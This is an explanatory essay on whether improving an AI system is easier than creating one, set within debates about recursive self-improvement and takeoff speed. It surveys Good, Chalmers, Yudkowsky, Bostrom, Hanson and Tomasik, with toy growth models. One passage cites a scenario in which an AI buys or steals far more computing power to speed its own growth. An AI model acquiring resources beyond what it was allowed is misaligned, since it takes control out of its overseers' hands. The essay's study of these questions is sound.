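# Creating a system from scratch versus improving an existing one, as a premise in arguments about recursive self-improvement

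## What the premise says and the comparisons it can mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. People who expect this process to be fast often rely on the premise that improving a working AI should be easier than creating it was. This premise can refer to several different comparisons, and we can infer very little about speed from the obvious ones.

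### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey, quotes the passage alongside similar predictions by Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann. Conitzer (2026) still starts from it in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*

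Suppose people build a machine, M, that designs machines better than they do. The conclusion that M can design something better than M doesn't follow without a further premise. M's skill only guarantees that it could do its designers' old job better than they did, for instance by reaching M sooner or with fewer resources. M can get past M only if the next step is not so much harder than the step up to M that the added difficulty cancels M's whole advantage as a designer. Von Neumann did state a condition of this kind. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, automata below some critical size produce degenerate offspring, and only those above it can produce more complex ones.

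Good's definition hides the gap, because his machine starts far ahead of every human designer. The gap matters more if the machine merely matches its designers and somehow has to take the design further. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked at this weaker starting point. Suppose humans can eventually create an AI that equals a human. That AI can then eventually create another of the same level, but there is "no logical implication" that either of them can improve itself without limit. Nor does having a level of intelligence bring the ability to create that level: chimpanzees, Hall remarks, will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. He also kept speed apart from reach. By his estimate, ten years of hardware progress would let human-level software do the same tasks 1,000 times as fast, which is a lot of work but still the same tasks. (Hall did end up believing in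 open-ended self-improvement, on the ground that the scientific community already manages it. He thought it would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.)

An earlier text, Good (1959), has the same gap. Good wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" once somebody designs a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", and puts it to work designing a better one, but he gave no cost for the better one. He expected rapid progress because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it approached a critical size, leaving "only a very short transition period" before a great many exceedingly good machines existed. He was guessing at what is now called takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

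Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed the term "seed AI" as his own in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI* (1999), and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Seed AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which the program probably begins with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond over many rewrites. This version relies heavily on the premise, because humans create only a small program and improvement has to supply nearly all of its intelligence, including the part that humans never managed to program by hand.

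### Three comparisons in the same words

"Creation from scratch" can mean building a working system where none of the kind existed, or building one without reusing an existing one. The costs can be wildly different. Inventing the first aeroplane took a long line of failures; a competent firm today can build a new one without borrowing a single part, because it knows that aeroplanes work and roughly how. With that in mind, "improving is easier than creating" can mean any of these:

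- (A) Edit or restart. There is one target, and two routes to it: change the system you have, or start from nothing. Creation here means building without reuse.
- (B) Next gain or total so far. The cost of the next improvement stands against everything it took to get this far, false starts included. Creation here usually means the first of its kind.
- (C) Refinement or new subsystem. Both happen inside one project. Refinement raises the performance of an existing system while keeping its basic design. New-subsystem design adds or replaces a component whose working principle the system did not have before.

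An engineer who calls a rewrite foolish is comparing editing a system with restarting it. Someone who observes that humanity took decades to get a working AI and then got a better one within a year is comparing the next gain with the total so far. Neither is addressing whether the remaining improvements are refinements or new subsystems. Good, for one, was not picturing refinements. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he wrote of the machines that would come after it, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If later machines run on new principles, the ease of tuning the old one is weak evidence about how hard they will be to develop.

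Yampolskiy draws a similar line in his taxonomy. He says ordinary self-improvement tunes a program's parameters or shifts resources between its parts, and soon brings diminishing returns once the easy gains are made. He reserves "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself and could replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach, more than once. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but not buying more memory. His usage is narrower than the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, which also covers a loop made entirely of refinements, for as long as it keeps going.

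### A toy example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that creating an AI system took 100 units of effort and its owners want it 10% better. Editing the system takes 10 units. Starting again takes 110 units, 100 to match the current system and 10 to improve on it. Within the editing project, a new subsystem takes 30 units and a refinement takes 5.

Edit or restart is then 10 units against 110, and next gain or total so far is 10 against 100, so improvement takes far less in both comparisons. The restart figure is high because it includes repeating the original work. It is probably too high, since a team that had learned from its first attempt would need fewer than 100 units to do that work again. The next gain takes few units partly because it is only 10%. Tripling the system's ability takes about twelve successive gains of 10%. At a steady 10 units each, they take 120 units, which is more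 than it took to create the system, so the premise is false for an improvement that large.

The choice between refinements and a new subsystem depends on how much each one adds. Suppose two refinements make up the 10% gain, so that each adds a little under 5%. Six refinements take the same 30 units as one new subsystem, and together they add about 33%. The subsystem is the better choice only if it adds more than that, or if fewer than six refinements are available.

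Now let the system do the work itself. At the start it supplies one unit of effort a month, and its supply grows in step with its ability, so a system that is 10% better gets through 10% more work. The first gain takes ten months. After that everything hangs on how the cost of successive gains grows. If each gain costs *g* times the one before, and each gain multiplies the supply of effort by *h*, then the time per gain changes by a factor of *g*/*h* every round. When *g*/*h* is below 1 the rounds get shorter and progress accelerates; when it equals 1 they stay the same length, which gives steady exponential growth; above 1 they get longer. With *h* at 1.1:

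| Cost of each gain | Cost of the 13th gain | Time for the 1st gain | Time for the 13th gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 10 units | 10 months | 3.2 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 31 units | 10 months | 10 months |
| 20% more than the one before | 89 units | 10 months | 28 months |

In every row, the thirteenth gain takes less than the 100 units that creation took, and a restart would take at least 100 units more than the edit. So editing takes less than restarting, and the next gain takes less than the total so far, whether progress speeds up, holds steady, or slows until the thirteenth gain takes nearly three times as long as the first. Knowing only that improving is easier than creating is therefore not enough to tell which of these is happening.

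Yampolskiy's survey gives an example closer to real software. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it is run on its own source code, it might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. (The percentages are his rough guesses.) Each pass takes far less work than writing a compiler, so by that measure improving one is much easier than creating one. The gains still stop, because a faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before.

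What an argument for acceleration needs, then, is a claim about *g* and *h*. The philosopher David Chalmers, who also wanted the first AI to come from an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, made such a claim openly. As Yampolskiy summarises him, the chain from a slightly better AI to a superintelligent one assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. That is an assumption about the system's ability to pay as the bills come in. Yudkowsky, in the later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took up Good's passage under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", and growth rates do seem to be the right thing to argue about. (The calendar also depends on generation time, the time that one trip around the loop takes.)

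### What "the system" is in modern AI

In the toy example, the system is a single object. But an AI product built on a large language model has at least three parts, and they respond very differently to attempts to improve them.

The recipe is the training code and data. Developers reuse most of it from one model to the next, mainly refining it and occasionally adding a new subsystem. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. For a major new model, developers usually train new weights from scratch instead of editing the old ones. The scaffold is the software around the trained model, including the tools it can call, the notes it can keep, and the loop that feeds results back to it. A programmer or the model itself can edit a scaffold in hours.

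Each model generation is therefore both a creation and an improvement. In the toy example's terms, the developers edit the recipe but more or less restart the weights. The research behind the recipe carries over, but they have to pay for training again, often more if the new model is larger. A new flagship model can count as "improving the existing system" if the system is the training code, but not if it is the trained weights. Yampolskiy raised a similar problem in 2015, when he asked what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if each generation replaces most of the source code. He suggested dropping the word and speaking of recursive source-code improvement, since in practice such a system is trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better.

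A small test by Conitzer shows how little effort one kind of creation now takes. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could, from scratch, in the environment it had. Given a single prompt with no real detail, the AI trained a small model without further help. When he then asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, "apparently not without some success". The resulting model was poor and far less capable than the AI that made it, which Conitzer attributes mostly to scale. "From scratch" here means that the AI trained new weights. It did not have to invent the language model, so the test is little evidence of what that would take. Conitzer suggests that a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI with sufficient resources to overcome the limit of scale and train a model more powerful than itself.

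People on AI-risk forums have argued at length about whether the seed AI picture fits systems like these. The sceptics point out that the seed AI was supposed to be readable, modular code, in which a clever program could find a flaw and fix it. A neural network's weights are instead produced by a search process that mixes what would once have been separate code and data, so a model that looked at its own weights would have no obvious line to correct. It can help train a successor, but training runs are expensive. One participant estimated that each candidate design would need a run costing over $2 million and at least twice as large as the one behind Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, and guessed that a proper search for better designs would take several thousand such runs. That comes to billions of dollars before anybody knows whether the search worked. The sceptics accept that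 there is a feedback loop but expect it to be slow and costly.

The best reply is that the argument was always about source code, which in deep learning is the recipe, while the weights are more like the compiled program. Nothing about neural networks stops an AI from editing a recipe. This seems right, but sceptics then ask how much there is to gain from such edits, which a developer often can't find out without training something. A bolder reply is that AI might learn to predict the effects of changing weights directly, much as it learned to predict how proteins fold. The objection is that working out a useful change to the weights takes about as much computation, and as much feedback from real tasks, as training does. Others would leave the weights alone and have the model build itself tools, much as people who are bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads become quite good at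 it once they have written a solver.

Each side is right about a different part of the system. The term "seed AI" describes the scaffold fairly well, since the model can read and rewrite that code within a day, though its weights stay the same. It describes the training recipe less well, because testing an edit properly can require a training run, and it hardly describes the weights. Even some people who find Good's broader argument convincing concede that self-rewriting would start more easily in a clean design than in a huge, opaque one.

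The comparison also depends on who does the work. Conitzer recounts that a working group at an October 2026 event, organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, set out to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement and soon found that its members had to be clearer about what they meant by it. Does it count if humans still do some of the steps and AI only speeds up the rest? Conitzer thinks that already seems to be happening. Yampolskiy classed mixed teams of humans and AI as "indirect" recursive improvement, and the broad definition, on which AI systems need only *help* produce their successors, includes them too. But the human share affects how quickly gains follow one another. Suppose that people supply half the effort in the toy example and their half stays fixed. A 10% better AI then raises the total effort by only 5%, so the second gain takes as long as the first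 if it requires just 5% more effort.

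## The case that improving a system is easier than creating one

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's one-paragraph argument as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Thorstad, a critic of the conclusion, counts Chalmers among the philosophers who have defended it at length. The claim that improving is easy comes in the middle of the argument, which ends with a larger claim.

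### Extendible methods

Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. He assumes in each premise that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead, stops the work.

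He argues for the middle premise like this:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

He points out that the second and third steps follow automatically, because an extendible method is by definition easy to improve into something more intelligent, so only the first step needs defending. The argument therefore doesn't prove that improvement is easy, and its success depends on which ways of making AI are extendible.

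Human reproduction is not obviously an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. It is the standard way to make a human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, is doubtful too, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks three other methods probably are extendible. Almost every program has had room for improvement, so a hand-written AI probably would as well. If machine learning or artificial evolution produced the AI, developers could improve the learning algorithm or evolutionary process and run it for longer. If emulation came first, he expects it to lead to an extendible method before long, since researchers could run the emulated brains on faster hardware,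 modify them, and learn from them how thinking works.

Modern AI comes from machine learning, which is an extendible method. The general point seems right, since people who have just got a method to work usually know of something to try next. The argument is weaker on how far the method has to be extended. Chalmers's AI may only match an average person, while his AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so the first extension may have to cross the upper half of the range of human ability. A method can have room for improvement without having that much. Yampolskiy's optimising compiler had some, but its gains soon ran out. Chalmers also points out how quickly new computing products make old ones obsolete, but faster chips account for some of that, and he doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence.

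An opponent could instead argue that humans are already at a peak of intelligence with no easy path upwards, or that we can create intelligence up to exactly our own level but not beyond it. Chalmers finds neither possibility very plausible. It would be quite a coincidence if the limit lay just above the human level.

### The proportionality thesis

Even if all of that is right, it only gets us from AI to AI+. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries on the first paper, Chalmers stressed that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this first step, and that extendibility plays no role in the next one.

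To get from AI+ to AI++, he assumes that design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, the best system AI₁ can design should be better than the best system AI₀ could design by a matching amount. AI₀ could design AI₁, so AI₁ can design an AI₂ that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂.

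In the version with ratios, a gain of 10% per generation multiplies the starting level by more than 100 after 49 generations. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite series of them raises the level only about 21% above where it started. The thesis matters because it distinguishes these two cases. It doesn't have to hold for every possible mind. Chalmers needs only some class of systems in which it holds for a hundred steps or so, if that many steps are enough for superintelligence. He also doesn't need "intelligence" to name a single thing. The argument could use programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers and that the abilities we care about rise with programming ability.

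He lists three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Diminishing returns worry him most. He responds that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human is small on the scale of possible minds, but was the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". A 10% gain in ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. He also doubts that designers would get stuck on a local peak, because they can spot a promising region some distance away and leap to it instead of climbing step by step.

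The Turing example is less helpful than it looks. It compares two people at one moment in history, when the computer happened to be within reach of somebody like Turing. A century or two earlier, the same gap in ability might have produced very little. The thesis needs evidence that each new level leaves the next one within reach, which a comparison at one level can't provide.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks illustrated the same problem with a parody. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain's capacity limits how far they can improve. Chalmers suggests that AI design may differ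 in these respects, but he considers the parody worth thinking about, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis it mocks.

The thesis also doesn't establish how quickly systems would improve. In Chalmers's formal version, a system's design capacity is the highest level of system it can create, however long that takes. This is reach in Hall's sense, and it leaves open whether the resources needed for each generation grow faster than the resources the designers can supply. Chalmers gets "soon" from a separate assumption, that systems at the level of AI+ will run on much faster hardware than human brains. He also uses speed as a fallback in case we are near the limits of good algorithms. Even then, he says, a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog.

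### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott challenged extendibility using computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that no methods are extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P = NP, a computer could quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, but most computer scientists think P does not equal NP. Sorting a list gets only modestly slower as the list gets longer, while the work of finding the shortest route through a set of cities can grow extremely fast with the number of cities under every known exact method.

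The proof depends on what "extendible" means. In McDermott's formal version, each step of improvement must produce a program that solves, in a reasonable time, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest families of this kind, and that size must grow with each step. If P ≠ NP, no method can do this indefinitely. Two other defenders of the intelligence explosion agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but replied that it doesn't matter here, because an intelligence explosion needs programs that vastly outperform humans, and humans can't solve such problems efficiently either. One of the two later reported that McDermott accepted this.

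So the theorem rules out something that Chalmers never needed. A simpler objection remains, that Chalmers didn't show real methods to be extendible *enough*. According to Chalmers, *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012) made the related point that no method is extendible without limit, and that a series of ever smaller gains converges. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum step of δ, which deals with the formal point. Whether actual systems can keep taking steps of that size is the same question that the proportionality thesis raises.

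### Yudkowsky's case for reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Chalmers's thesis and recast it as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He set out three possible answers. The returns might be so poor that the process dies out, enough to keep it growing about as steadily as the world economy has, or large and quick enough for an intelligence explosion.

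He defends the third. Humanity has had large returns from agriculture, science and computers, but nobody could reinvest them in a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, by rewriting its software or acquiring more and faster hardware, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

This difference between people and programs is real but not absolute. People do improve themselves at a higher level, through writing, mathematics and school, and self-improvement takes more than rewriting code. Those who expect a sudden takeoff often think the jump would come when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to revise that theory, not just its own source code. Sceptics reply that people would probably spend years adding one skill after another before an AI got that far, so progress would be more gradual and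 there would be plenty of warning.

Yudkowsky's other main argument comes from evolution. In a passage quoted in Maxwell's essay *Why AI may not foom*, he notes that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. Building a human brain doesn't seem to take 1,000 times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's, "even though human brains can build toys that are a thousand times as neat". The 2013 paper adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, a comparison he calls incredibly oversimplified. Natural selection has no insight, and it worked on these brains at a roughly constant pressure. If the returns to better brain designs had been collapsing, progress should have slowed badly before it got to us, and he sees no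 sign that it did.

People interpret the comparison between chimpanzees and humans in two ways. One reading is that modest tuning made an enormous difference, since the two species' brains have much the same gross anatomy. The other is that some late addition, perhaps the brain's ability to model and control itself, completed the system as the last gear completes a machine. Even defenders of the second reading suggest it only tentatively. The two lineages split long enough ago for considerable complex adaptation, so human intelligence could be the sum of many changes.

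Maxwell objects that the comparison of toys is unfair, because hunter-gatherers don't build things a thousand times as neat as a chimpanzee's. Modern people have the benefit of education, which evolution didn't provide. Maxwell also argues that evolution improved more than the mind's software. It may have changed the speed and density of neurons, the number of connections between them, the amount of brain devoted to abstract thought, and the inclination to use it. Cooking also supplied more calories for the brain. If such factors multiply together, raising six of them by 20% each nearly triples their product. An AI that can change only its software would improve just one factor, for a gain of 20%.

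This considerably weakens the evolutionary argument as evidence about rewriting code. It doesn't refute the argument, because Maxwell's restriction applies to an AI whose owners have kept it from getting extra hardware. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI buys or steals access to far more computing power, and defenders of a sudden takeoff often contrast this with our ancestors, whose brains took around five million years to grow fivefold. But if most of the gain comes from extra machines, the AI is no longer mainly refining a design, and Yampolskiy would class the gain with buying more memory.

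A selection effect further weakens the evolutionary argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised it against Chalmers's related claim that people can build AI because blind evolution produced intelligence. Any creature that asks how hard intelligence was to evolve must descend from a line in which it did evolve, so our own descent from such a line is weak evidence that evolving it was easy. Chalmers took this seriously enough to give his own evolutionary argument a secondary role. Even read charitably, the fossil record shows only that there was room for improvement between chimpanzees and humans, and leaves open whether there is room above humans.

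Yudkowsky expected a process that feeds back into itself either to peter out or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely fast takeoff. He thought anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. Maxwell objects that the equation Yudkowsky wrote next to this claim is ordinary compound interest, and that bank balances and rabbit populations follow it slowly enough for anyone to keep up. The same equation describes both slow and fast growth, depending on the rate.

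Yudkowsky's example from physics shows that the same return per generation can produce very different growth rates. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because it depended on the small share of neutrons that are released after a delay. If prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each generation would have been much shorter.

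### Recalcitrance

Bostrom put the question into a formula in 2014. As Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets it out, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

*dI/dt = O/R*

Optimization power, *O*, is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance, *R*, is how strongly the system resists improvement per unit of effort. When the AI contributes to that effort, *O* grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* stays constant, and faster if *R* falls. According to Benthall, Bostrom thinks the physical properties of computers will probably make a machine mind less recalcitrant than a human one. That is a reason to think machines are easier to improve than people, but a weaker reason to think they stay easy to improve.

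Benthall considers what happens if recalcitrance rises with intelligence, as it would if a system made the easy discoveries first and then had to search harder for the rest. Suppose effort is *I* + 1, in arbitrary units. If recalcitrance is fixed at 10, intelligence grows at a rate of 1.1 when *I* is 10 and 10.1 when *I* is 100. If recalcitrance is instead 0.9*I* + 1, the rate is again 1.1 when *I* is 10, but only 1.11 when *I* is 100. Growth is then nearly linear, and there is no explosion. As Benthall acknowledges, this argument is not decisive, because he chose a recalcitrance that rises as fast as effort does. If it rose more slowly, growth would still accelerate. But his example does show that low recalcitrance at the start is weak evidence that an explosion will follow.

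He then tries to find out how recalcitrant one central ability is, namely prediction. He models a predictor as a system that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes's rule, and he looks for the places where it could improve:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learns from data is by definition not part of the prior.
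- It could get better data, which has no upper bound, but it has to go out into the world for it.

He concludes from this that a system can't improve much by rewriting itself. It would mainly need hardware and data, and how hard those are to get depends on the environment.

The point about data is sound and applies to any AI. The first two limits are less worrying, because a system can be very far from perfect accuracy and top speed, and recalcitrance might stay low for most of the distance. The model doesn't specify how far along a human-level system would be. The third limit comes from treating the predictor in isolation. An AI developer who picks a network design because it did well in earlier training runs is in effect using data to choose a better prior for the next model. A loop in which each system designs a successor can do the same.

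### Whether code is easier to edit than a brain

The idea that self-improvement is easy gets much of its intuitive appeal from comparing a program with a brain. Unlike a brain surgeon, a programmer can read the code, copy the whole system, change a line in the copy, often see the result within minutes, and discard the copy if it breaks.

A writer on an effective altruism forum worried that people wrongly infer that advanced AI will be easy to edit because code is easy to edit now, though the writer wasn't sure anybody had explicitly made this argument. Physically, moving matter on a hard disk is not obviously easier than moving it in a brain. Code is easy to edit because people have built layers of abstraction, from assembly language to modern programming languages, that let them understand what the machine is doing. Perhaps they could build those layers only because today's programs are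 so much simpler than human minds. A program as complex as a mind might be just as hard to edit.

The replies broke editability down into parts. One is size, which does not matter much in itself. An advanced AI model might well need as much storage as a brain, but a big system can still be easy to understand.

Defenders of easy editing said that an AI should be easier to understand than a brain, and more like code, because people would have built it with a known design and objective. The objector partly agreed, but pointed out that we may know a lot about how children develop, or about what genes and schooling do, and still have no idea how to make a particular change in an adult brain. This fits modern AI fairly well, since developers know their training recipe in detail but can interpret very little of the resulting weights.

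The argument from copying held up better against the objection. The objector conceded that copying will probably remain a real advantage however complex AI becomes, because developers can run many experiments side by side, each with a slightly different change. But the objector saw a million copies of an AI researcher as a sudden population explosion, which may be dramatic but is different from one system getting steadily better at improving itself. In terms of recipe and weights, copying a trained model costs almost nothing and supplies more workers, but testing a change to the recipe still requires the expense of training new weights.

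The last reply was that developers can improve a system without seeing inside it. They can adjust the training process and look at what it produces, and if training takes less than the twenty years needed to raise a child, they will see the results sooner than anyone who tries a reform on human children. The objector accepted this and concluded that fast feedback was probably the central advantage. This advantage could still fall short if the system's thinking were even harder to interpret than ours, or if improvement on some tasks depended on slow real-world events that couldn't be simulated.

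So readability is the doubtful item on the list, at least for the weights. The objection mostly doesn't apply to copying and quick feedback, because neither depends on understanding how the system works.

### Which comparison each argument supports

The editability argument is mainly about comparison A, between editing a system and restarting it. It gives good reasons to work on the existing system, most clearly for the scaffold and the code in the recipe. Copies and fast feedback would also make new subsystems easier to test, but the ideas for what to test would still have to come from elsewhere.

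The argument from extendible methods concerns comparison B, which compares the difficulty of the next gain with that of all the gains so far. Chalmers accepts that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and he allows centuries for reaching AI but only decades for the next step. The evolutionary argument also supports the view that improvement is easier in comparison B, though its evidence comes from natural selection rather than engineering. On its first reading, it also lends some support to refinement in comparison C. On its second reading, in which one final component made the difference, it points to a new subsystem instead.

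The proportionality thesis and Bostrom's formula are also about B, but over many rounds instead of one. They give the conditions needed for gains to continue, which makes them more useful to an argument about takeoff than the claim that the next gain is easy. There is less evidence that those conditions hold, mostly the Turing and chimpanzee examples.

None of these arguments shows that refinement alone could lead from AI to AI++. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that any single extendible method would do so, and he expects more intelligent systems to keep coming up with new methods. So on comparison C, even the optimist's case depends on machines becoming intelligent enough to find new designs in time.

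## The case that improvement gets harder as a system advances

Chalmers and Yudkowsky expect progress to speed up once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that the work may get harder at that point.

### Improving something as intelligent as yourself

Tomasik asks why self-modification should make AI progress explosive. In the model he starts from, an AI's intelligence *I* grows at a constant rate, *dI/dt = c*, while humans do the engineering. Once AIs design themselves, the rate rises with their intelligence, *dI/dt = kI*, and growth becomes exponential. But humans can already read the source code of today's AI programs and are far more intelligent than they are, and it is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than to improve an equal. So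 if anything, he says, AI should be "exploding" faster now than it will when it has to improve itself.

He compares AI to a company trying to catch up with the market leader. The follower knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart, but the leader has to come up with something new. People who build early AI are in the follower's position, because human intelligence shows them what is possible. An AI that has reached human level has no better model to copy.

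The constants in the equations matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers add 10 points a year to an AI's intelligence, and that the AI working alone would grow by 2% a year. At 100 points, it would add only 2 points a year. It wouldn't match the engineers' pace until it reached 500 points, which would take about 80 years working alone.

But the engineers don't have to stop when the AI starts. If they continue, total progress at 100 points is 12 points a year instead of 10. So giving an AI some of the work doesn't slow progress by itself. Progress slows only if each further point gets harder to gain, or if the system becomes too complicated for humans to keep contributing.

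The gap in intelligence between designer and design is a poor guide to how hard the design is to improve. A steam turbine has no intelligence, yet engineers struggle to make a better one because the design has little room left for improvement. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding puts the efficiency of most of our machines at 15 to 40% of the physical maximum, so nobody can double it more than a couple of times. If a human-level AI still has a lot of room for improvement, it may not matter much that its designer is no smarter than it is.

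Tomasik's point about copying is stronger, and it fits modern AI well. Language models learn largely from text written by people, who give them a better example to copy, but no comparable body of text by superhuman authors exists. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample from the board game Go in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and far surpassed human level in three days.

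Vinding objects to calling such results a leap made in days, because people had spent decades developing the hardware and years developing the algorithm. The gain over earlier programs could also be modest. AlphaZero, a later version that also plays chess, drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. Attempts are also unusually easy to judge in Go, because every game ends with a clear result, whereas the designer of a new AI may need an expensive training run to get one. So a system can improve without a better model to copy, but it needs some other way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

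Speed and copying increase the amount of work that AIs can do in a calendar year, but they don't make the next improvement easier to find. Tomasik considers them perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to humans, since progress could be slow relative to the AIs' thinking speed and still seem extremely fast to us. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and it could also copy itself. He expects some of this effort to be wasted, because not every task can be divided easily among workers. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that faster minds would bring a one-time jump in output, not a permanently higher growth rate. That seems right if the speed-up happens once, but if each generation of AI can make the next one faster or cheaper to run, there will be a series of jumps.

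### Scarce ideas and tangled systems

Tomasik also says that startups exist partly because they can innovate faster than big companies, which have more bureaucracy and more old software. An AI could imitate this by creating its own virtual startups to try out radical changes, but proving a new design and moving everything else over to it might take a while.

Sceptics often treat two causes of slowing improvement as one. A market leader has already used the obvious ideas, whereas a big company may have plenty of ideas but a system too tangled to implement them. If good ideas are running out, the whole field slows down, and rebuilding a system from scratch doesn't supply new ones. If a system has become hard to change, only its owners slow down, and they can fix the problem by starting again. A startup overtaking an established firm is therefore evidence that the firm's system was tangled,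 and some evidence that the field still has good ideas left. An AI that could easily rewrite old code would have much less trouble with tangled systems, but it would still need good ideas.

In modern AI, the recipe and the scaffold are largely ordinary code, which can become tangled, and researchers have measured how such code decays with age. The weights are less prone to this problem because any mess in the old ones disappears when developers train new ones.

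### Whether details matter more than architecture

Hanson's argument is mostly about how much there is to improve. He debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008 and returned to it after reading Bostrom's book, in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In most big systems, he argued, the choice of architecture matters "a lot less than getting lots of detail right".

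Robin Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, and a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones. A much better innovator would need much better versions of all those modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard that it was coming and involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thinks that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and he expects the same of innovations in intelligence.

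Hanson argues against a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources is losing to a single human and, within weeks, takes over the world. He accepts that smarter machines might greatly increase economic growth. So even if he is right, the whole field could speed up together.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson defended Cyc, a huge store of knowledge that Douglas Lenat's team had entered by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier project that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Hanson called this view reasonable. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought.

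Language models support part of this argument. They would be of little use without their enormous knowledge, but they acquired it by applying one general method to a vast quantity of text, rather than from a team writing the entries. Details and architecture can therefore both matter, because the right architecture can let a system learn the details for itself. Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero also supports this. The program played better than its predecessor with a much simpler architecture and without the features that the earlier program's designers had built in.

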